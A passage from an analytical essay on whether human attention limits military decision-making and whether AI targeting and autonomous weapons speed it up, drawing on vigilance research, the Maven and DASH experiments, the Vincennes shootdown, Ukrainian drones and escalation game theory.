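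An army that collects less may also be surprised. If it grounds half its drones, its analysts can watch the remaining feeds carefully but could miss an enemy column moving through an area that nobody is filming. Critics can point out that plentiful data doesn't guarantee a warning either. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for the October attack more than a year earlier and judged it beyond the group's abilities. Having fewer sensors would not have prevented that surprise, though better judgement might have.

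Ukraine did choose to fly thousands of drones, but it had little alternative once Russia invaded. Suchman's remedy of diplomacy and demilitarisation is a real option for a government deciding whether to keep killing suspected militants in distant countries, but it is of little use to a country whose neighbour has invaded it. The two armies have together produced the pace of the fighting by what they bought, yet each still has to cope with the other's speed. They could agree to slow the pace, but neither can safely slow down alone.

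The critics' argument therefore best fits long campaigns against insurgents and strikes planned days ahead. In these cases the attacker usually chooses when to strike, and the hard part is identifying people. Lindsay (2023) notes that such limited conflicts tend to be drawn out and ambiguous, and asks whether AI would make them more effective or "just more complicated". Supporters of military AI have a stronger case when a ship is under missile attack or enemy drones have just found a battalion.

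The missile truck falls between these cases. Its crew sets the 40-minute deadline, but the headquarters decides how wide an area to watch and how many other vehicles the same officer has to review that evening. He may have two minutes for the truck because it is about to fire, which is the enemy's doing, or because 200 other possible targets are waiting, which is his own side's.

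## Is human attention what slows armed forces down?

A headquarters with overloaded analysts can still lose most of its time waiting for an approval, an aircraft or a file from another unit. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured what one person can watch, remember and decide, but armed forces have published few measurements of how long whole operations take with and without AI software.

### What laboratories have measured

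During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators hunting submarines were missing contacts as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this and published the results in 1948. He sat servicemen in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, the pointer jumped two steps, and the man watching had to press a key. The men missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later one.

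An analyst can therefore start missing things long before the end of a shift. Mackworth also found that men who rested for half an hour between half-hours of watching did not get worse. A force that copies this needs twice as many watchers per screen, unless it gives them other useful work in between. His clock test is a good model of watching a closed shed door for hours, but not of following a truck through a town, where the picture keeps changing and the analyst talks to the drone's crew.

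People can also keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at about seven items, such as digits. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four for people who cannot rehearse or group the items. An analyst following a launcher, two similar trucks and a bus is at Cowan's limit. She can follow more by marking the vehicles on a map. Experienced staff can also follow more because they group what they see, for example by treating four vehicles in a familiar arrangement as one air-defence battery. The limit most hinders people who face unfamiliar material and have no time to take notes.

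Choosing takes longer when there are more options, though the difference can be surprisingly small. William Hick (1952) asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and varied the number of lamps. Psychologists now usually write his result as

T = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

where T is the response time, n is the number of equally likely options and a is the time needed to see the signal and move. The last term, b, is the extra time for each bit of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Going from 10 options to 20 then adds less than 0.2 seconds. Hick's law therefore cannot explain why an officer needs minutes to choose among 20 trucks. Hick's participants already knew which key went with each lamp,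 while the officer has to work out what each truck is and how bad a mistake would be.

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists, argue that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second in almost anything they do. A typist at 120 words a minute hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needed 5.5 seconds to take in one of the cube's roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which is about 12 bits a second. By contrast, the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. This gap appears to illustrate the volume argument.

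The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, which is closer to an analyst's work. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepted it for conscious tasks.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits a second includes only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so a typist who hits a key harder adds nothing to it. An analyst who reports a launcher in one of a million map squares has delivered about 20 bits. That is two seconds' work at 10 bits a second, but she may have watched empty road for three hours to find the launcher. The estimate doesn't measure the time she spent looking, so a commander can't use it to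 work out how many feeds an analyst can watch or how many analysts to hire.

Software can do much of the looking, but people then have to deal with its alerts. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and that a program flags nine of them along with 2 percent of the other vehicles. The analyst gets about 209 alerts, of which 200 are false. She no longer has to look at about 98 percent of the vehicles, but with so many false alerts she may soon stop taking them seriously.

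In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) collect figures on excessive alerts from other fields. In a survey by the company Vectra AI, teams that guard computer networks reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not act on two thirds of these alerts and said 83 percent were false. In hospitals, between 85 and 99 percent of alarms are invalid. Conklin and colleagues expect the same on submarines, where some alerts come from the way the system was installed and never clear. They propose showing busy sailors fewer low-risk alerts but have not yet tested whether this helps.

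### How many machines one person can supervise

When machines do part of the work unaided, a force needs to know how many of them one person can supervise. Roboticists call this number fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated it in 2003 from how long a machine can run without attention (its neglect time) and how long its supervisor needs to deal with it each time (the interaction time):

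fan-out ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can patrol alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can look after nine others in the meantime, which makes ten in all. If the drones move to a crowded town and each needs two minutes of attention after every four alone, the operator can handle only three.

The formula assumes that machines need their operator's help one at a time. In a battle, several may need it at once because the same event, such as sudden jamming, affects them all. Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore added the time that machines spend waiting for their operator, which lowers the estimate.

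In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated Tomahawk missiles that could switch targets in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but the participants had to decide which one to redirect when an urgent target appeared, while also doing other tasks. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where controllers do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also concluded that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

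Cummings and Guerlain's study is good evidence for part of the volume argument. People have a limited capacity even when the machines are highly automated, and beyond it they make slower and worse decisions. But a force that knows the limit can plan around it. A ship that launches 16 missiles can assign two people to supervise them, or its designers can shorten the time each redirection takes. This particular limit is also for one task and one set of screens. Even for these missiles, it could be anywhere between 12 and 16, because the study tested only three group sizes.

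### Overload or misjudgement in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. American and Afghan soldiers were searching a village and feared that the people in the vehicles were coming to attack them. A drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat system.

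The analysts reported possible children, but the crew in Nevada doubted it, and one crew member complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The ground commander heard that there were adolescents instead, and soldiers could take adolescents for fighters. When the helicopters fired, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from his troops and driving away.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the drone crew. He also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. In January 2011 *The New York Times* reported that military officials also saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of text and radio exchanges, and had not given the reports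 of children enough attention.

Misjudgement explains more of what happened than overload does. An overloaded crew would have lost reports roughly at random, including some that pointed to an attack. This crew noticed the report of children, argued about it and passed on a weaker version. Its mistakes mostly made the vehicles look more dangerous, and it had three hours. Overload may have contributed, because busy people tend to hold on to their first interpretation, and a calmer crew might have asked the analysts what they had seen.

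The case therefore gives only limited support to buying software that finds things in video. A program that drew a box around a child would have given the crew a warning they had already received from people. It might have helped if the box had also appeared on the ground commander's screen, because the crew could not then have softened the report before it reached him. Staff at the command posts could have provided the same check, since they were supposed to question what the crew said.

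### Queues and bottlenecks

From inside a busy headquarters, it is easy to confuse a shortage of staff with a limit on what people can do. In an invented example, 30 items arrive for review every hour and an analyst needs five minutes for each. Two analysts can review 24 an hour, so the backlog grows by six an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 48 items are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours before anyone looks at it. A visiting official might well conclude that people can't keep up with modern sensors, but a third analyst would raise capacity to 36 an hour and prevent the backlog.

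Three analysts would still be busy 83 percent of the time, above the level at which Cummings and Guerlain expect performance to suffer. A fourth would lower that to about 63 percent. Software that cut each review to three and a half minutes would let the original two barely keep up, provided it did not also send them more items, which critics who predict a rebound expect it would. At this scale, a force can choose between software and staff based on cost and quality. If 3,000 items arrived every hour, it would need 250 analysts constantly on duty, and hiring would no longer be realistic. Ukraine, with thousands of drones in the air, is closer to this second case.

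Clearing the backlog may still not make the force much faster. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes from first sighting to impact, with 60 minutes for analysis and 40 for approvals, flying time and everything else. If software makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes six minutes and the strike takes 46, just over twice as fast as before. A missile crew that can fire and hide in 40 minutes still gets away. Even instant analysis would leave the other 40 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 described how it applies to speeding up part of a calculation.

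The share of time spent on analysis varies from strike to strike. In the 2003 attack in Baghdad, most of the hour passed before commanders rerouted the bomber, but the published times do not show how much of that period people spent examining the report and how much they spent deciding whether to believe it.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The most quoted evidence that software lets fewer staff do the same work comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army headquarters that developed the Maven Smart System for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

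Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She was studying how the Army had managed to build the software, and she considered it inappropriate to publish details of its use. She does not specify whether the two cells matched on the number of targets, the time per target or something else. She also gives no error rates, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

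The two head counts may also cover different groups. The 20 people sat in the corps's cell, while the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. A fair comparison would add the people who support Maven's users from outside the cell. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them and collect complaints. The corps also developed Maven through exercises against practice targets, whereas the cell in 2003 was looking for real people who were trying to hide. Satellites, networks and guided weapons also improved in the two decades between.

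The claim has grown stronger with repetition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had "required" 2,000 in 2003, which goes further than saying they matched another cell's performance. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has also given a more modest figure, crediting Maven with planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying *The Economist*. The figures don't contradict each other, because planning a campaign differs from handling urgent strikes. But they show that a hundredfold saving in one task can't be assumed for military staff work in general.

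Even if the saving was large, much of it may have had little to do with attention. Before Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images, and people passed requests by hand from analysts to commanders to firing units. Maven highlights images for an analyst to check, which saves attention. It also delivers the images and carries the request through each approval, which ordinary networked software could do without AI. Probasco does not separate these effects, so her comparison can't show how much the recognition software contributed.

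That software was also less accurate than the analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Current versions may do better. Probasco describes soldiers who switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. This is sensible, but it requires someone to have time to monitor the accuracy.

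Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come closer to a controlled test. In a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), military crews in Las Vegas work through simulated battles with and without AI tools. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers write the tools for these exercises. After the first round, in 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

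In the second round, in July 2025, the tools had to match weapons to targets, and officials have given conflicting accounts of how well they did. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Errors like this are hard to catch because the plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't check the forecast.

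The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, made a similar claim in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said the tools were 16 times faster than people, while Claude's figures imply 120 times for a batch of plans. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund thought one correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent. A captain who took part told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

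Claude and Ohlund could both be right about accuracy. People also make plans that don't work, so software can match them and still produce bad plans. But neither gave the human error rate for that round, so "on par" could mean that the people and the software both did well or both did badly.

The number of plans matters as well as their quality. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would not work. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 would need two and a half hours to read them. The tools ranked their suggestions, so he would probably read only the first few, and the ranking would largely determine his choice.

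For the third round, in September 2025, the Air Force did publish a figure for people. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the service's own account, written by Henley, reports that crews took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard. These are the strongest published figures in favour of the volume argument. Ohlund explains that crews and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, including tables of missiles and jammers, and that under pressure the people often forgot or misremembered them, which also fits the laboratory work on memory.

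In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund also listed reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and gave the crews an hour to solve them. One junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. Because the real data are secret, everyone worked with approximations, which made the crews' knowledge of actual weapons less useful. The result is therefore weak evidence of how experienced planners would do on a familiar problem.

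The best tool also had human help. Its makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. If that took days, comparing one minute with 19 leaves out most of the work, though a force could reuse some of it for later plans. The Air Force did not publish success rates for the other tools, and one participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions". The simulation did not fully include weather, so the third round did not properly test whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

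By the Air Force's count, producing plans is also only one of 13 steps toward a plan its forces can carry out. If each step took equally long, which is unlikely, doing one instantly would save about 8 percent of the time.

In May 2026 the Air Force tested tools for identifying what the sensors had found, matching weapons to it and producing plans, all together. Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). This is a large gain over more of the chain, but his team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers have since collected data on the crews' workload,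 but gives no figures for how many plans were usable. The Air Force could separate the effect of the tools from that of practice by having half the crews start with the software and half without it.

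## Does an opponent's speed force decisions onto machines?

The time an opponent leaves for a decision ranges from less than half a minute, when a missile is flying at a ship, to weeks or months in a campaign. Software that drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19 helps a force only if the enemy could do something important in the 18 minutes saved. Supporters of the tempo argument tend to assume that the enemy usually can.

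### Missiles at sea

The tempo argument works best on a ship. Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The distance at which a radar can first see a missile is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 15 metres above the water therefore first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 290 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 86 seconds. At 850 metres a second it arrives in about 29.

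The crew can't use all of that time to think. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 800 metres a second. The interceptor takes about six seconds to travel 5 km, so they have to fire it that long before the missile reaches that distance. That leaves about 63 seconds to notice, identify and decide on the slower missile, and 17 seconds for the faster one. If four of the faster missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, he has about four seconds for each.

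The last defence on many American ships is the Phalanx, an automatic gun with its own radar that can hit a missile only within about 1.5 km. A fast supersonic missile can cross that distance in under two seconds. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has hit them. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can order the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the gun still finds and tracks the target, but a sailor has to fire.

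Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four modes of Aegis, the combat system that links radar to missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. In manual mode, people control most of the steps. In the next two, the computer does progressively more to prepare a shot, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In the fourth, auto-special, Aegis fires by itself at anything that matches rules the crew entered beforehand.

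Crews also write rules that only label or warn. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, one rule made Aegis label an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Ordinary airliners fly far lower and slower. The crew can think about such limits for hours before any missile appears, as delegation in advance is meant to allow.

Sailors can die when a ship's defenses wait for the crew to act. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, was on standby and never fired. Missiles like these are so fast that a machine has to decide when to fire, but people can still choose when to switch it on.

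### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the Vincennes still had the Stark in mind a year later. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the last minutes from the ship's computer tapes and the crew's testimony.

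The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing instructions for flights from Iran. A sailor checking transponder signals then saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He saw it only once, and it may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He announced a possible F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else questioned the identification.

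By the time Rogers fired, several of his crew believed in an aircraft quite different from the one on the tapes.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only a type of code that civil aircraft use | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Turning off the route to attack |

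Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He got permission to attack at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. The first reports that it was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude. The officer he relied on for air threats had the correct altitude on his own console but didn't check it, and told the investigators that he had reacted to people and that data didn't mean anything to him.

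A look at the console would have taken a second or two, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the mistake. Rogers was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks, and one petty officer was shouting reports that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts told Fogarty that stress may have led crew members to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain followed the same aircraft at the same time and judged that it was not a threat. His task was easier because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

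Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This is a good reason to show a captain the altitude clearly, but a poor reason to let the computer fire. Aegis could not recognise aircraft types, and people had supplied the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14". An automatic mode that acted on those labels could have fired sooner than Rogers did.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe had some interest in playing the error down. He had at first announced that the plane was diving and outside its corridor, as the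 Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out.

Crowe also listed the lack of time among the problems Rogers could not control. But Rogers had some influence over it, because he had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, close to a working airfield. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew more time, and that operating near an airfield can remove much of this advantage.

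### Drones that lose their operator

In Ukraine, drones finish attacks by themselves mainly because jamming cuts the link to their pilots. In this method, called terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks a vehicle on the video. Software on the drone then tracks that vehicle in the video and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the connection.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation, so a force using the latter often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Manufacturers have an interest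 in such figures, and the two kinds of drone may not have faced the same jamming or the same targets.

The software typically locks on from about 1 km in combat. A small drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, longer than the faster anti-ship missile takes to cover 25 km. A pilot with a working video feed therefore has time to steer and even to change his mind.

Russia's response to jamming also suggests that the link between pilot and drone matters more than the pilot's speed. Russia attached long fibre-optic cables to its drones to carry the video and the pilot's commands, which radio jammers cannot block. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and once chaired Ukraine's government committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that the cables had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. A better connection to the pilot would not have solved the problem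 if human reactions had been the main cause.

Some evidence does point to human limits. CSIS also mentions tired operators, a shortage of soldiers and the difficulty of learning to fly a drone. With autonomous features, training can take as little as 30 minutes. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes electronic warfare as a main driver of autonomy, but also mentions the need to react within fractions of a second. These are good reasons to build the software, but most of them have nothing to do with a Russian commander making decisions faster than a Ukrainian one.

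Terminal guidance was rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range attack drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot described a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away and said he could not have hit it without the software.

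These accounts show rapid growth in the number of drones that use AI but don't give their share of all drones, the total of which has also grown. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year by 2025, so even hundreds of thousands with AI would be a minority. Some soldiers also distrusted the technology. One told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with vehicles moving over rough ground.

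By 2026 some drones did more than finish an attack that a pilot had started. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate without satellite positioning by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control near the target. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites a weapons expert who told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets "as they find them".

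If nobody confirms those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and Ukraine has gone further than earlier accounts described, in which operators keep control of lethal decisions. But the drone mostly targets supply vehicles, which are not fast. The difficulty is keeping a connection to the drone over 100 miles of jammed airspace.

The difference affects what a force can do about the problem. Cables, relay drones and better radios can return control to the pilot, at least at short range. But a sailor gets more than 17 seconds only if the force detects the missile earlier, for example with a radar aircraft.

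### Strikes with hours or days to spare

For planned strikes, staff usually have the 72 to 96 hours that American targeting doctrine allows. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there after an officer spends half an hour checking it. The target may have to be hit before a particular attack begins, but the attacker often set that date.

Supporters of the tempo argument can reply that small delays add up over a campaign. But a force with enough officers can review several strikes at the same time, so its last strike of the day need not be late. The length of a single review matters little unless the target is about to move. In the missile truck example, the force has 40 minutes in all before the crew moves.

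Leaders often have even longer to decide whether to start or widen a war. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and most of his advisers first leaned towards air strikes. They argued for six days before he announced a naval blockade. A faster decision would probably have been more dangerous, because the Americans did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

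### If the other side may delegate first

A force with enough time for people to decide may still remove them from its decisions because it expects its opponent to do so. Game theory can show when this makes sense. Suppose states A and B each choose either to let machines fire without a person's approval (delegate) or to require it (wait). The tables list invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

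| | B waits | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by waiting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by waiting. A therefore delegates whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. People who say "automate or lose" have this game in mind.

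Now suppose that delegating alone brings less advantage, or causes more accidents:

| | B waits | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to wait if it expects B to wait, since 4 is more than 3, but it should still delegate if it expects B to delegate. Both sides waiting and both sides delegating are stable outcomes, so the result depends on trust. Let p be the probability that B waits. A can expect 4p + (1 − p) from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) from delegating, so waiting is better when p is above one half. If waiting against a machine scored 0 instead of 1, p would have to be above two thirds.

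Two states are in the game shown in the first table if the side that delegates alone gains more than it loses, and in the second if it loses more. That side may win battles, but it may also shoot down airliners or its own aircraft and start fights that nobody ordered. Pete Hegseth judged that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, which amounts to choosing the first table without estimating its numbers.

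Whether an opponent's speed forces decisions onto machines can depend on the weapon. A ship that keeps its gun under manual control may sink, but a gun with a range of 1.5 km doesn't pressure an enemy's headquarters to decide faster, so one navy can automate its guns without starting a race. When the targets are bridges and depots, a force may lose so little by waiting for human approval that it should wait whatever its opponent does. A race is most plausible for weapons that can attack the other side's forces before it can respond, such as large swarms near a border.

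States would also have to know what the other side is doing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side may hold back because it expects the other to retaliate against cheating. But a rival can't tell whether a drone needs a pilot's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Restraint is easier to check when it involves things others can see or count, such as how many drones a state keeps near a border.

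### Escalation at machine speed

The largest loss from delegating decisions to machines would be wars that nobody chose. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) noted that researchers had given little systematic attention to how autonomous weapons affect peace and stability. The evidence still consists mostly of analogies, games and near misses.

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and spread the fighting before people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the new risks that other writers expect from military AI. The term is an analogy to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. By American regulators' account, an investment fund's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price.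 High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell even faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Each program had largely done what its makers intended, and the damage came from how they interacted. Two states' weapons could interact in the same way, with no exchange to pause them and no way to undo the deaths. But sell orders travel almost instantly, while missiles take minutes and ships take days. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace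 or between forces already within range of each other, and leaders might still have time to stop it from growing.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, examined how the fear of speed could change what states do. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk with the same title as his 2019 article, in which he used military history to ask how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, crises and escalation. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat, and might pose a large risk in a crisis. A state that expects to lose within hours has a reason to shoot first or to switch its weapons to automatic before it knows what its opponent intends.

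Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that automation bias could make unintended escalation more likely. But they expect some automation in nuclear forces to reduce accidents and give leaders more time. For example, a program that compares readings from several sensors in a second leaves a president more time to think, while an automatic launch system removes that time.

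Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran a RAND Corporation wargame in which players acted out a future confrontation involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, with autonomous weapons on both sides. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, they concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The game shows how escalation could happen but not how likely it is, because the players were not real leaders and there was no matching game without autonomous weapons to compare it with. Wong and colleagues recommended more games and suggested studying past accidents in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians, such as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

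The best-known argument for delay comes from a false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. A real missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Soviet ground radars would have detected it some minutes after the satellites did, but they detected nothing. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

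Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so popular accounts go too far when they say, as they often do, that he prevented a nuclear war. He made his own judgement within minutes, and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The case also doesn't show that people are more reliable than computers, since on the Vincennes the computer had the altitude right and the crew had it wrong. In both cases a second source of information contradicted the alarm. The Soviet command had time to wait for the radar data. On the Vincennes, the contradicting information was already on a console in the same room as Rogers, but nobody checked it.

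The Soviet Union could also wait because its missile submarines would have survived to retaliate. According to NTI, Horowitz expects leaders who are less sure they could retaliate to be more willing to automate their nuclear forces. A ship is in a worse position because it can't take the first hit and then decide.

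## Does the person who approves a recommendation still decide?

When an opponent's actions leave minutes or hours for a decision, armed forces usually keep a person involved by having an officer approve what software recommends. The officer keeps the authority to give the order, but her influence on the outcome depends on how often she notices a wrong recommendation and what happens when she refuses one.

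### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why checking a machine's work can be harder than doing the work. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. People who no longer do the routine work also lose the practice that would have prepared them for the difficult cases.

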